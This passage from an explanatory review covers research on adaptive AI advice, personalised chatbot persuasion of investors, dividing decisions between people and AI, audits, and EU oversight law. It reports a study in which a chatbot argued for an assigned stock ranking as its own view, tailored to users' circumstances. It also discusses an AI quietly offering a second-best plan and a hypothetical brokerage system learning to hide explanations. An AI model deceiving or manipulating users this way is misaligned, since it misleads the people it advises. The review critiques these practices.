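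Once the estimates had settled, the system gave whichever type of help had the highest Q. For example, if people in one situation where the AI was wrong had been right 60% of the time with no help and 40% of the time with a recommendation and explanation, the system would give them no help.

It did not keep learning about each new participant, although their answers could move them from one situation to another. It also had little data to learn from. The 3,408 decisions covered 256 combinations of situation and help, an average of about 13 each, so some of its choices were probably due to chance.

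### Did adaptive help beat fixed help?

The researchers tested the system in two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people who used the accuracy version made significantly more correct decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. This was true whether they had a low or high need for cognition. In the second experiment, the accuracy version also did better than always showing only an explanation or choosing the help at random.

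Tailoring AI advice to each person sometimes helped them do better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people without help. In the second, participants with a low need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

Improving what people learned was harder. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the learning version than from the accuracy version. But neither they nor people with a high need for cognition learned reliably more from the learning version than from a fixed recommendation and explanation. In the larger experiment, learning did not differ significantly between any of the adaptive versions and the fixed ones.

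The gains in accuracy depended on the researchers telling the system when the AI was wrong, which is information no real system would have. Because there were only two options, a system with this information could simply have recommended the other one whenever the AI was wrong, so the comparison with the AI alone is uneven. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this design choice is unrealistic and say they made it to keep the comparison simple. In practice, the system would have to rely on an estimate of the AI's confidence, and it would sometimes hide good advice or show bad advice.

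It is also unclear how much the system gained from adapting to the person. To maximise accuracy, it mostly showed advice when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. Need for cognition did not significantly affect which type of help was best for accuracy (p = 0.10), but it did affect which was best for learning (p = 0.002). The experiments did not test a version that adapted to the question but treated everyone alike, and such a version might have done just as well.

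In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from an explanation alone than from a recommendation with an explanation, but they also followed the AI more when it was wrong. They may have thought carefully about a misleading fact and found it convincing. If so, getting people to think harder will not always protect them from bad advice.

### Predicting what a person will do with a suggestion

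Another approach is to estimate how a particular person will respond and choose the suggestion accordingly. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, show that an AI that always suggests the best action can leave people worse off than without it. A shop owner might accept advice to close a failing product line but refuse the next step, borrowing money for a new one, and end up with neither.

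The method estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what they will do if they reject it. It starts with an assumed model of the user rather than data from other people, and revises its estimates using Bayes' rule. In a simple version, the AI might start by treating every acceptance rate as equally likely. After the user had accepted one of five suggestions, it would estimate the chance of the next acceptance as (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 29%.

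Suppose the best plan is worth 10 to a user, a more modest plan is worth 7, and her usual habit, which she keeps if she rejects the AI's suggestion, is worth 2. If she has a 20% chance of accepting the best plan and a 90% chance of accepting the modest one, suggesting the best plan is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 on average and suggesting the modest one is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, so the AI should suggest the modest plan.

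Dieckow and Murena tested their method only in a toy environment, so its accuracy in predicting real people is unknown. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) addresses a related problem. It uses small models of why someone acts against their own goals so that an AI can adapt before the person loses interest.

Adapting advice in this way may be dishonest. The shop owner asked for advice and received the second-best plan because the AI expected her to reject the best one. She may be better off, but she doesn't know that a better plan exists, and the AI may have misjudged her. Showing her both plans and explaining the risk of stopping halfway would avoid this problem, though she would have more to read.

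### Fitting the argument to the investor

Chatbots can also adapt their tone and arguments, which may change people's decisions without improving the advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested both kinds of adaptation on 240 Americans who had invested in shares before. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again.

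The researchers used real market data but hid the companies' names and gave a case for and against investing in each. They chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, by rotation, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement.

For half of the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their personality, for example by being more talkative and using exclamation marks with extraverts. Separately, for half of the participants, it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age, income and household. A quarter therefore received both kinds of personalisation and a quarter received neither. Neither kind changed the evidence about the companies or the order of the chatbot's arguments.

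| | Standard tone | Personal tone | Standard argument | Personal argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Average shift in likelihood of investing | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

Personal arguments clearly changed the rankings. The second row measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places apart they put each stock, so swapping two neighbouring stocks counts as 2, and the largest possible distance is 4. Participants started an average of about 2.65 from the chatbot's ranking. Those who heard personal arguments closed about 56% of that gap, compared with 37% for the others.

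Personal tone had no reliable effect. The increase from 40.8% to 53.3% was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the personal tone did not bring people's rankings any closer to the chatbot's (second row).

The last row makes the result less alarming than the rankings alone suggest. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and this row shows how much their ratings shifted in favour of the chatbot's first choice over its last. Participants' ratings moved substantially towards the chatbot's preferences, but those who heard personal arguments moved no further than those who didn't. Personalisation may have mattered most to people who found two stocks almost equally attractive, because a small change in their ratings could reverse the order.

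Participants who heard personal arguments did not rate the chatbot as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, nor its answers as better. The study had 240 participants, so it could have missed small differences in these ratings. Still, a company that judged its chatbot only by customer satisfaction might not notice that personalisation was changing its customers' decisions.

People noticed the personalisation, rating how far the chatbot had tailored its recommendations to them at 5.57 out of 7 when it used their circumstances and 3.39 when it did not. They also reported being more influenced when it used their circumstances. Telling people that a chatbot uses their personal information may therefore not be enough to stop it influencing them. An exploratory analysis suggested that less experienced investors were more susceptible.

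In earlier research, personalised arguments were not always more persuasive than general ones. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written political messages tailored to people's demographics persuaded them no more than general messages did. In large studies of conversations with AI, relevant facts and the chatbot's instructions and training affected persuasion more than personalisation did. Arguments based on a person's circumstances may be more persuasive in financial decisions because those circumstances are often relevant to the decision.

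### Advice for the person or an argument aimed at them?

An investor close to retirement may have good reason to prefer a steady company to a risky one, so an adviser who used her age to choose a recommendation could be helping her. The chatbot in the stock experiment, however, used people's circumstances only to argue for a ranking it had already been assigned. If the rotation had assigned it a different ranking, it would have used the same investor's age to support that one.

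A user who sees one conversation cannot easily tell these two practices apart. In both, the chatbot mentions her age and connects it to a company's prospects. She could tell the difference only if she saw what it would have recommended to someone else, or what reasons it would have given for the opposite choice.

This matters most when the organisation behind the chatbot has an interest in the decision. The adaptive system for exercise questions learned which help made people more accurate because the researchers rewarded it for accuracy. If a brokerage rewarded a similar system for each trade a customer made, the system would learn which presentation led to the most trades. It might learn to hide the explanation from nervous customers because they traded more without it, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

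The stock experiment used an invented task, but personal financial advice from chatbots is already available. Rahman and colleagues describe a ChatGPT feature, introduced in June 2026, that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for later answers. Rahman and colleagues recommend that designers show users the AI's goals and the personal information it uses, let them control personalisation, and measure changes in users' decisions as well as their satisfaction.

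Personalisation also requires information that people may not want to share. The chatbot in the stock experiment had each person's ethnicity, income, education and values, among other details. The exercise system needed less information, but a workplace version would still record what each employee gets wrong and how much they like to think. An employer might be tempted to use that record to decide whom to promote. Dieckow and Murena's approach needs no questionnaire, but a history of accepted and rejected suggestions can also be revealing.

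### Putting people in the wrong group

A system that adapts to a trait has to measure it, and short questionnaires make mistakes. The exercise system divided people at the median of a four-question scale. If both true scores and measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the share of people who end up on the wrong side of the median is

share misclassified = arccos(√reliability) ÷ π

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.8, about 15% of people would be in the wrong group. Most of them would be close to the median, where the two groups hardly differ, but the system would treat them as if they belonged to a distinct type.

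Classifying people by their performance has a similar problem at the start. Someone who usually answers 75% of safety questions correctly has a 25% chance of getting the first one wrong. If she did, the exercise system would class her knowledge of safety as low until she had answered more questions.

A system can correct this kind of mistake only if it keeps collecting evidence. Suppose an adaptive system classifies a doctor as too ready to follow bad advice and stops showing her recommendations. It then gets no new data on how she uses them, so it cannot detect that she has improved or that the classification was wrong from the start. Bail courts likewise cannot observe how the defendants they keep in jail would have behaved if released. To check its classification, the system could occasionally show the doctor a recommendation, preferably on a case where a mistake would do little harm.

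### When the advice is no longer the same

Two people's responses to AI advice are easiest to compare when both received the same advice, as in Mei and colleagues' food experiment. But a chatbot used at work or at home may draw on earlier conversations or information about the user's job, or adapt its reasons to the user's apparent concerns. Two people who say they asked "the AI" may therefore have read different arguments or even different recommendations.

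This can make a difference in advice look like a difference in how much people rely on it. In the first section, Ben ended with lower odds than Ana because he gave the same signal only a quarter of its proper weight. But he would have reached the same low odds by giving the advice full weight if a chatbot had shown him a weaker case, with a likelihood ratio of 1.41 instead of 4. An employer who assumed that both had seen the same advice might then send Ben for training he didn't need.

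To tell these cases apart, an employer or researcher needs a copy of what each person saw. They can also ask the chatbot the same question several times, changing only the user's profile, and then repeat it with the profile unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance. There may be a good reason for an investor's recommended portfolio to change with her age, but a change with her ethnicity, which was among the details given to the chatbot in the stock experiment, should be investigated.

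## How should an organisation divide decisions between people and AI when people differ?

An organisation can get better decisions from the same AI advice by changing which cases go to a person, which person decides them and who checks the result.

### The cost of three options

Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to calculate who should decide each case. They started from the AI's score, which costs almost nothing to obtain. For each score, they compared three options: the AI decides alone, a person decides without seeing the score, or a person decides after seeing it. The best option is the one with the lowest value of

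m × V + C

where V is the expected loss from wrong decisions, m is the cost of one miss in dollars, and C is the cost of the person's time. V counts each miss as 1 and each false alarm as 0.5, because the radiologists' own choices implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss.

Suppose a miss costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $500, and a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. The AI gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of disease, and 40 of them have it. Treatment is worthwhile above a one-third chance, so the AI alone would treat all 100 and raise 60 false alarms. Its V is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 per patient, which costs $300. A radiologist working alone misses 10 of the 40 cases and raises 20 false alarms. Her V is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20 per patient, which costs $200, plus $10 for her time.

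The table gives the cost per patient for this score and two others. All the figures are invented.

| AI's score | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Person who uses the AI correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **$50** | $80 | $65 | $55 |
| 40% | $300 | **$210** | $240 | $150 |
| 90% | **$50** | $95 | $70 | $55 |

If we ignore the last column, the AI should decide the cases with scores of 5% and 90%. The radiologist should decide the uncertain ones without seeing the score, because seeing it would make her decisions worse. If she could combine the AI's information with her own correctly, she should see the score of 40%, and her cost would fall to $150. She would also make slightly better decisions than the AI at 5% and 90%, but the improvement would be worth only $5 and her time costs $10.

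Whether to pay for the radiologist's time also depends on how much a miss costs. At a score of 40%, her V is 0.10 lower than the AI's, so paying her $10 makes sense only if a miss costs more than $100.

Agarwal and colleagues report results for airspace opacity, a cloudy area on an X-ray that can be fluid, pus or blood in the lungs. If missing an opacity costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, most of them without the AI. The division that minimises mistakes would also save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having radiologists decide everything alone. If radiologists used the AI correctly, they should see its score far more often. Even then, if a miss costs $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

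These calculations treat each condition separately. A hospital would save little time by leaving opacity to the AI if a radiologist still had to check the same X-ray for broken ribs. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they were receiving only cases that were difficult for the AI.

### A test with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) went further and tested several ways of dividing decisions. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability that each statement was true, and the researchers used these answers to calculate which statements the AI should decide alone. They then compared five arrangements with new participants, four of which appear below. The first row is a benchmark.

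| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with it | 74.9% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decided the statements it rated less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true. Most of the gain came from dividing the statements this way. Showing people the AI's probability for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But when people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. An organisation that must have a person decide every case may therefore do better by showing them the AI's advice, although the radiologists did not benefit from it on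 average.

The best division can change when the AI does. The researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, people should still decide some statements, but far fewer. Combining people and the AI would then be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. This estimate assumes people would respond to a given probability from the new AI as they did to the same probability from the old one.

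### When it matters who decides

The radiology calculation uses average losses, so it gives the same answer whichever radiologist is on duty. In the example, the averages at a score of 40% could come from two very different radiologists.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | $160 | $140 |
| Finn | $260 | $340 |
| Average | $210 | $240 |

A rule based on the averages would hide the score from both, and the average cost would be $210. Showing it only to Eva would lower the average to $200. Sending every such patient to Eva and showing her the score would lower it to $140, so choosing who decides can matter much more than choosing what they see.

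But Eva can't read every X-ray. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) treats limits on each person's workload as a separate problem from the cost of their time. If Eva has time for only some patients, she should take the ones where she would improve most on the person or AI that would otherwise decide. Her accuracy may also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people who improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire, so giving Eva an easy case in the morning could add to her fatigue and lead to a mistake in the afternoon.

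Overall averages can also hide what each person is good at. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test with three simulated experts who labelled images. Each knew four categories well, and their average accuracies were all between 43% and 45%. A system that learned whom to ask about each image got substantially more accurate answers than one that chose an expert at random. Real colleagues would probably differ less sharply, because the researchers deliberately added errors outside each expert's specialities.

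The burden of asking someone can also vary, for instance when a specialist is busy. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from past decisions how people respond to different presentations of the AI's advice. When the burden changes, the method can find a good arrangement without further training. In tests that included data on radiologists, it matched or outperformed the comparison methods.

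Adjusting the rules for each person may bring little benefit if everyone keeps receiving the same mix of cases. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues could partly predict how well people would do with the AI from their answers to comprehension questions, their effort and their accuracy on the first few statements. But tailoring the rules to these differences barely raised predicted accuracy. The AI and a person are about equally accurate on cases near the cut-off that determines which of them decides, so a small change to the cut-off reassigns only cases where the choice has little effect on accuracy. The researchers did not consider sending particular statements to particular people, which produces most of the gain in Eva and Finn's example.

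### Can executives learn their own tendencies?

In their MIT Sloan Management Review article, Meissner and Keding recommend making executives aware of the biases towards AI that go with their decision-making styles, having an outsider check important decisions, and deciding in teams. They report no tests of these recommendations, so evidence for them has to come from other settings.

Feedback can help people reject wrong AI advice. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser that was always wrong persuaded far fewer people if they had learned the right answer after each conversation. Shaw and Nave also made people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers, although they combined feedback with payment. Neither team taught people about their decision-making styles, so these results support showing people their mistakes rather than telling them what type of decision-maker they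 are.

Feedback doesn't always work, though. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the right answer after every statement, but their accuracy barely changed with practice. They also remained overconfident. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They might have done even worse without feedback, but the experiment couldn't test this because everyone received it. Their task was also harder than learning to ignore an adviser that was always wrong, because they had to learn when to believe an AI that was usually right.

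General instruction has limits too. Before the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, gave them figures on its accuracy and tested their understanding of the instructions. The radiologists still treated the AI's predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

Training should address the belief that is wrong. For executives who overrate their own judgement, Meissner and Keding suggest explaining the AI's benefits and the data behind its advice. But the fact-checkers gave the AI's information about the right weight and their own too much, so showing them how often they had been confidently wrong might help more than explaining the AI. The fact-checking study's researchers contrast this overconfidence with the radiology experiment, whose results they attribute to too little confidence in the AI.

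Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests another approach in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Developers could train an AI to focus on information that its users tend to overlook. A radiologist would then be right to treat its prediction as independent evidence. Such an AI might be less accurate on its own but more useful to her.

### A second reader

In Meissner and Keding's second recommendation, the outsider would be an uninvolved executive or a knowledgeable adviser, who would look for signs that the decision-maker was shifting responsibility to the AI or clinging to control. How much a second opinion helps depends on how independent it is.

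Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours, independently of each other, and a hospital follows up if either of them sees one. Together they miss 1%. Then both start using an AI that also misses 10%, and each copies its answer half the time. If the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, each radiologist still misses 10%, but the pair now misses about 3.3%, because both sometimes copy the same mistake. An audit of each radiologist separately would show no change, even though the hospital was missing about three times as many tumours. The hospital could avoid this by having the second radiologist decide before seeing either the AI's answer or her colleague's.

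Two independent readers also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly suspects a tumour in 10% of healthy patients, at least one will suspect one in 19%, so someone must settle their disagreements.

A reviewer who sees the first decision applies their own decision threshold. Supervisors of American immigration officers, for instance, reduced disagreement with a risk tool by overruling officers who wanted to release people. In a company, a reviewer who would share the blame for a failed investment might make a cautious executive even more cautious. An outsider looking for misplaced caution should therefore know how much risk the company wants to take, and should not suffer personally if the investment fails.

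### Deciding in teams

Meissner and Keding also hope that teams will balance people who follow the AI too readily with those who resist it. This can work for numerical estimates. If a delegator adopts the AI's forecast and a skeptic ignores it, the average of their estimates gives equal weight to the AI's forecast and the skeptic's own. But that works well only if the AI's forecast should get about half the weight. With three delegators and one skeptic, the average would instead give it three-quarters.

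A team making a yes-or-no decision can lose information about how sure each member is if it votes before combining their estimates. To judge the radiologists' accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues averaged five specialists' probabilities for each patient before converting the average into a yes or no. Suppose three specialists put the chance of disease at 45%, 45% and 90%. With a 50% cut-off, they would vote two to one against disease, even though their average is 60%.

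Agarwal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wallsten and Diederich (2001) that averaging several experts' probabilities can be highly informative even if some experts are much more accurate than others, as long as they do not lean in the same direction. If team members see the AI's recommendation before forming their own views, they are likely to lean the same way when the AI is wrong. Meissner and Keding's claim that different perspectives "always improve human decision-making processes" is therefore too strong. Their advice to treat the AI as one more team member makes more sense if the other members write down their estimates first.

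### What a banker adds for the customer

A person may be worth including even when they don't make the AI's advice more accurate. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. The researchers developed an AI to recommend investments and showed its recommendations to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers significantly changed the kind of advice customers would receive without lowering its average quality.

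The researchers then invited customers visiting the bank to invest money provided for the experiment. After making a first decision and judging the risks, each customer received one of three kinds of advice at random: the AI's advice, advice from bankers using the AI, or the same bankers' advice described only as coming from a human. Customers could then revise their investments.

Customers followed the bankers' advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and were better off financially as a result. Mentioning that the bankers had used an AI made no significant difference, so customers did not seem to believe that bankers and AI together gave especially good advice. In a separate online experiment, the banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust, which means people felt more comfortable relying on the advice.

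One weakness is that the AI's advice and the bankers' advice differed in content as well as source, so some customers may have preferred the bankers' advice for its content. The online experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

An organisation that compares only the accuracy of advice would miss any benefit from customers following a banker more often than an AI. Suppose following the advice leaves a customer €100 better off on average. If 50% of customers follow the AI and 60% follow a banker who gives equally good advice, the banker adds an average of €10 per customer. Including the banker is worthwhile if their time costs less than that.

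The same effect could harm customers, because better advice was not the reason they followed the bankers more closely. If following the advice left customers €100 worse off, the banker's involvement would cost them €10 each. A bank could also gain its customers' trust by having a banker approve the AI's advice without reading it.

### What an audit should measure

An organisation can find out how its people work with an AI by comparing, on similar cases, the accuracy of the AI alone, each person alone, and each person with the AI. These invented results show why it needs all three measurements.

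| | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| Hugo | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| Ines | 85% | 82% | 90% |

Gita and Ines gain the most from the AI. Ines should use it, but the organisation would do better to let the AI decide Gita's cases. Hugo should work without it. If the organisation looked only at how much people improved, it would count Gita as a success, and it would miss that the AI was making Hugo worse if it looked only at accuracy with the AI.

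To measure how well people decide alone, the organisation has to withhold the AI's advice in some cases, preferably chosen at random. It should also have people check a random sample of any cases the AI decides alone, or the AI's mistakes may go unnoticed. The results should show misses and false alarms separately, since one may do much more harm than the other. They should also separate cases with confident AI scores from those with uncertain ones, because a person may help in only one of these groups.

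Breaking the results down by person requires many cases. In Martin's analysis of the radiology data, the measured change in accuracy with the AI had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points from one observation to another. The approximate margin of error for one radiologist's average change is

margin of error = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √number of patients

With 60 patients, the margin of error for a radiologist's gain from the AI is about 2.4 points in either direction, while the average gain was only 0.5 points. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 1,350 patients per radiologist. Large differences are easier to detect, but a small audit can't reliably rank radiologists whose gains differ by a point or two.

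Chance can even make a professional look incompetent. In one of their analyses, Agarwal and colleagues found that three radiologists seemed worse than random guessing at telling patients with a condition from those without it, and attributed this to the small number of cases. An organisation can allow for chance as Yu's team did, by moving each person's result towards the average:

adjusted gain = average gain + r × (measured gain − average gain)

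Here r is the share of the variation between people's measured gains that reflects real differences. For example, with an r of 0.2, an average gain of 0.5 points and a measured gain of 5.5 points for one person, the best estimate of that person's true gain is 1.5 points.

If an organisation tests 100 employees at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to be affected by the AI even if it affects nobody. The organisation should therefore test those employees again on new cases before changing how they work.

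### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, lending and medicine. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include advising executives on corporate investments. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

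Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

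Other laws may prevent an organisation from letting the AI decide alone. As Yang and colleagues note, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rely solely on algorithms. In the first table of this section, a hospital that cannot let the AI decide alone should show the radiologist scores of 5% and 90%, but still hide a score of 40%.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people often cannot do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable without correcting its mistakes. People also differ in how well they oversee an AI. All the bail judges could override the algorithm, but only a small minority did better than it. A rule that gives every overseer the same power will prevent some mistakes and cause others.

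Article 14 also warns against relying too much on AI, but not against relying on it too little. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and such a warning could have led them to give it even less. Neither article requires an organisation to measure whether its overseers improve decisions.

Oversight can still be useful even if it doesn't improve ordinary decisions. Someone has to notice when a system breaks down, as the child-protection workers seemed to do when a fault distorted some of their risk scores. People who want to challenge a decision also need someone who can explain and change it. An organisation could use an audit to decide which employees have the competence that Article 26 requires. The audit could include some deliberately faulty AI outputs to see who notices them.
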